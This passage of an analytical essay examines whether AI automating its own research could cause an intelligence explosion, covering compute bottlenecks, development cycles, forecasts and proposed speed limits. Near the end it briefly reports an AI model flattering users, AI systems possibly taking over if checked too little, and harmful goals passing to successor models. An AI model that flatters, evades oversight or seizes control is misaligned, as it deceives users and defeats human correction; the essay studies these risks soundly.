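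By that test it can, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew, and an experiment that was large in 2016 would be tiny today. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the training runs for the company's newest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not reduce the number they ran per employee to match. The second estimate of the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

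Both estimates depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. But the estimate for OpenAI given earlier puts research compute in 2024 at nine times final training compute. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

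The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, even 0.89 would still allow research to become about 300 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

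Estimates from other industries suggest a much tighter limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that they imply a maximum speed-up of between 2 and about 100 times, and that an elasticity of 0.7 for US manufacturing implies 5 or 6 times. But these estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times implausible and expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would mean a limit of at least 32 times. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and no data yet confirm it.

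### Getting more from the same chips

A laboratory that is short of compute can run smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers can also use small runs to predict some results of large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

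One objection is that some findings appear only at large scale. Barnett found that the compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled every year. Counting innovations also gives minor adjustments the same weight as breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two innovations, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they measured between 2017 and 2023, and both help large models most.

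But researchers may not need large experiments to discover an idea that improves large models. Google's researchers trained the first Transformers in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla correction took hundreds of training runs of different sizes, many of them expensive. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory could probably still find ideas like the Transformer, but it might have trouble telling which would work in its largest models.

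AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could look for bugs before a run starts, stop the run as soon as its result is clear, and compare that result with every earlier one. If a laboratory now wastes half its experiment compute on faulty or uninformative runs, eliminating the waste would double the number of useful experiments, but this could happen only once. Choosing better ideas to test could help more, though that gain has a limit too.

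More efficient code is more promising because its effect can repeat. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* therefore argues that the production function alone cannot settle the question. The function describes how much research a laboratory gets from its labour and compute at one moment, but not how the resulting ideas make the same chips more productive later. If the number of useful experiments doubled with every doubling of efficiency, the limits in the table would keep rising, and acceleration would again depend only on whether r exceeds 1.

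Better code can ease the limit on computing power only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful. If researchers always need near-frontier experiments, better code does not help, because the newest models use the same efficient methods and still take just as much computing power. Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments cannot be so important. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

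The reply is weaker than it looks. Larger models also increased the benefit of earlier discoveries, so measured progress could have continued even while new discoveries slowed. But if the supply of chips were fixed, training runs would stop growing, and the number of near-frontier experiments would no longer fall.

The best-developed argument that a bottleneck could stop self-sustaining acceleration altogether concerns the compute needed for experiments. A shortage would stop acceleration if near-frontier experiments are essential, but would only slow it if small experiments are usually enough. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite this limit. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company's supply of chips is still growing.

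### Data and results that are hard to check

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can grade within minutes, but many research decisions can't be judged for weeks. If a model needed 10,000 graded decisions to learn how to choose good experiments, and each grade required a two-week experiment, a laboratory that could run 100 experiments at a time would take almost four years to collect the grades.

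Some goals have no score that captures what people want. Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, points out in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that a model can predict text more accurately without being more useful to the people who use it. He accepts that AI agents will soon be good at lowering a single number such as the loss. But the best researchers make many ideas work together, and improving one measure often makes another worse. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

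In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users, although the company's usual tests had looked good. In *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier essay for his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert doubts that AI could watch for such problems. He also writes that when his team trained a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find that an agent could not have reached by steadily improving a score.

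In a comment on the same essay, a reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied that the forecasts Lambert criticises already allow for messy research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumes that AI that automates only the engineering would make research about 5 times as fast. The speed-up reaches 25 times only once AI can do everything the best human researchers do, including work with data. By the scenario's estimate, people would need about five more years to build such AI without AI's help. The reader expected the first speed-up to be closer to 3 times. On this view, hard-to-check work delays full automation but does not prevent it.

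Data might also run short. If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, as some researchers argue, laboratories would have to keep finding or making it. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers can expand the supply of post-training data more easily than that of pre-training text, and that AI could help build the tasks used to train models. According to an analysis they cite, most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would matter less.

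AI-made data and tasks still need an outside check. If a model writes the exercises and also marks the answers, training can strengthen its mistakes along with its skills. A program can mark answers in code and mathematics, but it often cannot judge the choice of a research direction, so people may have to stay involved there longest.

Difficulty in checking results seems more likely to limit acceleration to some areas than to stop it. Efficiency research has some good measures, such as loss on unseen text, and AI could keep improving scores on them while making slow progress on qualities that are hard to score. Difficulty in checking would stop the loop only if further efficiency gains depended on those qualities.

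### Research taste

Research taste is skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in it, which fits its own tests, where Claude rarely improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already good. Good taste may speed up progress a lot. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

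Anthropic replies that its evidence still implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good taste. People would spend most of their time setting a direction, which Anthropic puts at under 10% of the work, and each of them would steer much more research than before.

By Amdahl's law, this would speed up research a lot, but the gain would not keep compounding. If choosing a direction takes 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast. It can't get any faster unless the company hires more people with good taste or that 5% shrinks. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress would then slow down, as it did in the example with limited compute. If AI never developed good taste, the acceleration therefore could not sustain itself, though it might stop only after several years' worth of progress in a short time.

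Anthropic also thinks models may not always lack research taste. They once couldn't explain why a joke is funny and later learned to, and research taste could be another such skill. Claude's rising score on the moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn is some evidence for this. But explaining a joke is a weak comparison, because the internet contains many explained jokes and far fewer records of why an experienced researcher dropped one idea and kept another. Laboratories do now collect such records, though, whenever their staff work with agents.

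*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, compares each new AI model to a picker who can reach apples only up to a certain height. The model can make some improvements by itself, and it quickly makes most of them. Further spending on it then brings little, and human work becomes worthwhile again until a more capable model arrives. If this is right, progress would come in jumps, one for each generation of models.

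These jumps could add up to an acceleration if each new model came sooner or could do much more than the last. But because progress comes in jumps, a burst of discoveries just after a release is poor evidence of a lasting change, and a lull a few months later is equally poor evidence that the loop has failed.

Lambert doubts that AI will develop the rarer kind of judgement needed to invent new approaches. He expects it to become extremely good at improving existing methods, but worries that this will not be enough to produce abilities such as learning continually from experience. If most progress consists of small steps, as Anthropic believes, a lack of new approaches would hardly matter for a few years, but it would become a serious obstacle once language models came close to the best their current design allows.

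### Friction in large organisations

Lambert calls his general view "lossy self-improvement". He argues that a runaway loop requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that nothing is lost along the way. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects losses to grow as companies add more agents and computing power. He thinks that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

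Whether progress looks like a straight line depends on the scale. Steady gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index form a straight line, but each point takes about the same percentage increase in effective compute, so effective compute has to grow exponentially to produce them. Lambert's straight line could therefore describe exponential growth in efficiency, though he rules out a growth rate that keeps rising.

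Part of his case is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The complexity brake is mostly another name for diminishing returns, which the Jones equation already includes. Patents per person are also weak evidence of what happens when the number of researchers can double with each improvement in software.

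Lambert's point about adding more agents is harder to answer. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) shares Ho and Whitfill's objection that economic models set no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

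Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, identifies two separate limits on AI research. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Agents also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid all trying the same thing. Copies of one model are especially likely to try the same thing because they share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

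Better tools can raise these limits. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, let a company use more AI labour at once, and AI researchers can share code and results without years of training. Trammell works out how fast such tools have to improve:

| Improvement in tools for working in parallel | Effect on acceleration |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as AI labour grows | No effect |
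| Faster than AI technology improves, but more slowly than AI labour grows | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady growth | Growth may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

Nobody has measured which row applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and recording when additional agents begin to duplicate work. A laboratory could run this test now, and it would be much cheaper than most other proposed experiments.

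The last source of friction Lambert describes is competition for resources inside a company. Leaders decide which teams get chips, and he doubts that they would hand billions of dollars of computing to agents without human control. Most of what agents do now costs less than a million dollars a day. He thinks this friction will never go away but describes it as minor. It would stop acceleration only if people insisted on approving every large experiment and did so as slowly as they do now. Competition between companies gives people a reason to decide faster.

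The past year supports Lambert only in part. In his earlier essay he predicted a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, but METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. By March 2026, he expected a huge step that year as AI improved the whole development process. A single large step followed by steady progress would fit both his later view and METR's findings.

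### Chips, power and capital

AI progress depends on chip factories, power stations and investors as well as research. Anthropic lists several things that could hold AI back even if models themselves could keep improving, including the pace of chip production, the expansion of the electricity grid and the speed of connections between chips.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued for five years, the largest runs would need almost five times their current share of the world's chips. At some point, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

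Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report by *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Over three years, cancelled projects totalled $85 billion. Cunningham and colleagues add that political and social barriers could stop acceleration even if it were technically possible. For example, rules that delayed the release of new models could reduce the revenue that pays for chips.

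Money could run out too. If a country's spending on AI computing started at 1% of its economic output and that share doubled every year, it would reach 32% after five years, which is more than most rich countries' total investment. Cunningham and colleagues call this the risk that "we run out of GDP". Spending could keep growing that fast only if AI raised output a great deal, which is the economic loop described earlier. Otherwise, investors would stop paying long before spending reached a third of the economy.

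Shortages of this kind could not by themselves rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because the term is defined for a fixed supply of chips, but they would slow progress immediately. The laboratory described near the beginning doubles its effective compute four times a year, and half of that growth comes from new chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, research would have to go twice as fast to keep effective compute growing at the old rate, without any additional chips for experiments.

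## What accelerating cycles would mean over months and years

Even a laboratory with all the chips it wants has to finish a model before that model can help build the next one. The length of a development cycle therefore limits how often gains can build on each other. Ord calls this length the generation time and argues that researchers who model AI progress have neglected it.

### What sets the length of a cycle

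AI has already shortened coding, debugging and many small experiments. Large training runs are harder to shorten. Training Llama 3.1 took 31 million chip-hours, which is about 80 days on roughly 16,000 chips. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can either train an equally good model in half the time or train a better one in the same time. Cutting an 80-day run to one day would take more than six doublings of efficiency that could otherwise have gone into a more capable model.

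Faster progress gives laboratories some reason to accept shorter training runs, because a long run locks in the methods available when it starts. Epoch AI analyzed this trade-off in 2022 for a laboratory that wants the best model by a fixed date and whose methods improve at a steady rate. It found that no run should last longer than the methods take to become about 2.7 times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the limit is eleven months. It would fall to 80 days only if efficiency grew about a hundredfold a year.

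Reinforcement learning might even take longer as models train on longer tasks. Suppose an attempt at a task takes ten hours and training needs 200 rounds of attempts, each using the model the previous round produced. The rounds would take 83 days. More chips would allow more attempts per round but wouldn't shorten a round.

Releases have come closer together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 fourteen months after Opus 3, Opus 4.5 six months after that, Opus 4.6 three months later, and Mythos Preview after another two months. The time between releases doesn't measure a full cycle, though, because a developer can post-train several models from one pre-training run, and outsiders rarely know when a run began. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

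Some feedback loops are far shorter than a training run. In seconds, an agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects the gains from such loops to run out quickly, because a better scaffold can improve the same model only to a limited extent. At the other extreme, a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades to develop.

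### Faster than exponential, but finite

The doubling times that added up to 55 months assumed continuous improvement. Real development comes in steps, and Ord shows that this makes infinite growth much harder to reach.

Suppose every cycle takes three months, and each new model squares a capability score that starts at 2. Over a year, the score rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The first cycle contains one doubling and the fourth contains eight, so the time per doubling falls from three months to about eleven days. This growth is faster than any exponential. But the score stays finite at every date, because only four cycles fit into a year and each ends with a finite score.

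Infinite growth in a limited time would need infinitely many cycles, so the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Even a gain of one point per cycle would then lead to infinity. If the cycles don't shrink that fast, growth stays finite over any limited time, however large the gain per cycle.

Ord doubts that cycles can shrink that far and thinks an explosion might go through four phases. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles shorten and the growth rate rises. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as methods approach their limit.

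A minimum cycle length would change the earlier example with r = 1.2, in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and each later one takes about 11% less time than the last. If no doubling can take less than a month, the laboratory reaches that minimum after about 46 months and 16 doublings. From then on, efficiency doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year without ever becoming infinite.

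A rising growth rate therefore doesn't show that an infinite explosion has begun. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date. Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI simply made all AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

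### Extrapolating from Anthropic's pace

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led several forecasters to expect dramatic progress within months. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field) within a year. She argues that better models will speed up researchers more and more, who will then produce better models sooner. Because ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace, and has to increase even faster to raise the pace further.

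Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment, and she thinks the uplift could plausibly be substantially more or less than tenfold. The extrapolation holds only if the acceleration keeps compounding, and METR's published data can't show whether the pace doubled once or is still climbing.

The table below shows how much this assumption matters. In each row, a laboratory starts at twice its old pace and makes the progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace.

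| What happens to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old pace | 10 years |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
| It doubles every year | 2.2 years |
| It doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 1.4 years |
| It doubles after every year's worth of progress | 9 months |

The fourth row roughly extends the recent past, because Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the year its pace doubled. In the last two rows, progress causes the next doubling, so the doublings come closer together over time. A forecast of superintelligence within a year requires either something like the last row or that little further progress is needed. A sceptic can accept all of METR's finding and still expect the second row.

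### Several years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's model for Forethought starts later, when AI can do all AI research. They assume that the laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that the number of chips stays fixed.

Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much faster software would improve. Five AI researchers, when asked directly, guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Their answers about each separate source of speed-up implied 14. Software supplies only about half of overall progress, so software alone would have to speed up about twice as much to produce the same overall gain. From these answers and other evidence, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times for software, with a median of 8.

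If the pace stayed at eight times the old one for a year, the laboratory would make eight years' worth of software progress, or about four years' worth of overall progress. But the pace would rise or fall depending on r, and the simulation draws r and the other inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

| Overall progress, at the recent pace | Chance within a year | Chance within four months |
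|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, or from GPT-3.5 to o3. Six years of progress would be about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Forethought cites a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt that this could turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as top experts into 30 million far more capable ones that think four times as fast.

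Thirty years of progress in one year is not possible in this model. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so thirty years of progress would require it to grow by 30 orders of magnitude, but Forethought's highest estimate of the room for improvement is 16. A laboratory could make more progress than that only with a new paradigm that raised capability without much more effective compute.

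Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is too cautious in holding the number of chips fixed, since laboratories would probably keep buying more. But it leaves out any pause for people to understand results or check safety, and it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between AI labour and experiment compute. At an elasticity of 0.8, a fixed supply of chips would limit research to 16 times its old speed. The median laboratory could still start at eight times its old speed, but it would have little room to accelerate before harder problems slowed it down.

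### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will be able to do all AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs than a team of the world's best human AI researchers. All of its authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of them, saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

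The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment, from which they calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They then use several methods to estimate a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
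| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. The dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because they rely heavily on data from one company. If staff overestimate their uplift or Anthropic's index overstates its recent progress, several of the dates will be too early.

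Another problem with the February date is that in August, even the model's fastest-progress version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues keep the model and discard the simulated futures that don't match that speed-up. This works if the model was right about how AI progress happens and wrong only about the numbers. If it left something out, the remaining simulations may match November for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, their forecasts moved later.

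Other forecasters have changed their minds too. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Since many of these people revised their forecasts after reading METR's assessment, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

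Clark's forecast is less open to this objection because he made it in May, before the assessment. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, starting with models much less capable than the best.

Ege Erdil, who led Epoch AI's work on the returns to research, is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely and that even 20% is high enough to need a plan.

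The six-year simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assumes that software research is fully automated, so it is not a forecast for the early 2030s. If full automation of AI research came in 2027, both the simulated growth and Forethought's compressed year could begin almost at once. A ten-year delay in automation would delay the predicted explosion by ten years.

### Three scenarios from Anthropic

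Anthropic describes three possible futures without giving dates or probabilities. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement can't come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, companies would keep changing for years as they learned to use existing models. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

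In the second, AI does most of the development work, but people still set research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI designs and builds its own successors, and the pace depends almost entirely on computing power and on how efficiently AI uses it. People mostly oversee and check the work.

Anthropic thinks the second scenario is the most likely and the stall is unlikely. Evidence from its own research fits the second scenario so far, since its staff still choose the projects. A hundredfold or thousandfold gain for a whole company is much harder to support, because the company would have to remove nearly every bottleneck outside the work that AI does. Anthropic merges eight times as much code per engineer as before, but its models improve only about twice as fast.

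People inside a laboratory may also find it hard to tell the second scenario from the third. They could keep approving research directions long after they had stopped understanding the reasons for them. The laboratory would formally still be in the second scenario, but people would no longer be directing its research.

### Fast and slow parts of the world

AI progress would speed up some fields more than others. Software and mathematics would probably advance fastest, since a computer can run a program or check a proof in minutes and the next attempt can start right away. Other fields have to wait for patients to respond to treatment, buildings to be built or voters to decide.

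Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of clinical trials. If AI made the laboratory work 100 times as fast, the drug would still take just over six years. AI could help design better trials and find suitable patients sooner, and it might produce many more drugs worth testing. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Anthropic similarly says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

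Construction has similar delays. AI can draw up plans for a power station quickly, but builders still need a site, permits and heavy equipment, some of which other customers have already ordered. Robots might eventually speed up construction, but manufacturers would have to build the robots first. Elections also come on fixed dates. If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year term of the US House of Representatives.

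Even software has slow steps. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Fixing them then became the bottleneck, because each repair has to reach every organisation that uses the software without breaking anything else.

Because of these delays, most people might barely notice an intelligence explosion at first. A laboratory could make several years' worth of progress before hospitals, factories or courts had adapted to the models it started with. The delays would slow AI's economic effects much more than AI research itself, which needs no clinical trials and can use new software the same day.

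### Testing, oversight and lawmaking

Shorter cycles leave less time to find out what a model does before it helps build the next one. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. An assessment of that length can finish before the next model arrives if the cycle is six months, but with a one-month cycle, two newer models would have appeared by the time METR published its findings.

AI can run many tests itself, and those tests will get faster along with the rest of development. But people still have to decide what to test, and a two-day audit can't catch problems that appear only after weeks of ordinary use. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to accelerate the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research and deliberation inside companies. Larger jumps between models would also take away the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful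 ones. In the worst case, a single model with harmful goals could pass them on to all its successors.

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Cotra described a dilemma for human oversight. Checking everything done by AI systems doing research slows the work down, but checking less may give the systems enough freedom to take over. Better methods of control could ease the dilemma by showing which work people can safely leave unchecked, but only if researchers develop those methods in time.

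Faster development cycles also make small leads matter more. At the old pace, a three-month lead over a rival is a modest advantage. If both companies work ten times as fast and stay three months apart, the leader is ahead by progress that used to take two and a half years. The rival then has a strong reason to skip tests, and the leader may find it harder to justify a delay.

Legislatures work more slowly than either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If the current trend held, a law that took 18 months to come into force would apply to models with time horizons 32 times as long as those of models at the time it passed. Lawmakers could partly avoid this problem by regulating measurable quantities, such as pace or computing power, instead of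 particular abilities that models may soon surpass.

### A threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI development. This threshold is useful because a company could cross it, and know that it had, well before AI can replace its researchers.

A threshold based on pace is hard to apply because pace is hard to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows, and becomes clear only after several models. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, using evidence that outsiders can't see, and it already disagrees with Cotra about the answer. A threshold doesn't slow development by itself, so its value depends on what a company has to do after crossing it and on whether someone outside the company can decide that it has.

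### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of the most advanced AI.

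The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to the pressure on laboratories to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

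Ord's result helps explain why a waiting period could work. A waiting period sets a minimum length for the cycle, so gains can't compound infinitely often. With a 14-day wait, at most 26 generations fit into a year, and with a 90-day wait, only four. The same wait also matters more as cycles get shorter, since 14 days adds 8% to a six-month cycle but almost half to a one-month cycle. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

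Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are short because, in the model, only a few generations pass before AI research is fully automated. The estimates also assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the acceleration, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If small improvements were exempt, a company could release many modest updates, none of which counted as a significantly more capable model.

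Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The waits would total 84 days under his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before a critical level of capability. The best argument for a short wait is that it lets Anthropic learn how to enforce such a rule before a longer one becomes necessary.

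Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks, but its researchers kept working, so the run will start with better methods. The time was still useful for security, since Amodei reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

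### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligent AI may become, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A waiting period delays the use of a model however capable it is, whereas a capability limit would hold a company at a given level until it had adequate protection. A laboratory that solved its safety problems quickly would therefore lose little time.

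The laboratories would need a common way to measure capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which expresses a model's loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among. Perplexity has no maximum score that models soon reach, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, early enough to stop.

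Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work together on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks companies could easily manipulate perplexity and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record supports the first objection, since a limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity would have allowed the far more capable o3.

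Kaplan's objections apply to using perplexity as the only measure. A measure that combined perplexity, reinforcement learning compute and tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to evade, but also harder to agree on. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (2026) expresses doubt that all the leading developers will settle on one approach. A company that believes it is behind has the most to lose from a limit its rivals have already passed.

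### Legal limits and a pause

A law could bind every American developer at once, so a careful company would not have to slow down alone. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated. The government would also need a measure of capability growth that holds up in court, and judging by METR's range for Anthropic, a company could easily dispute one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

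The main argument against any national limit is that foreign developers could catch up. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as competition allowed.

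Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This would be hard to verify because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would directly slow the feedback loop if experiments are as important as most researchers think. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use, because the same chips can run experiments and serve customers.
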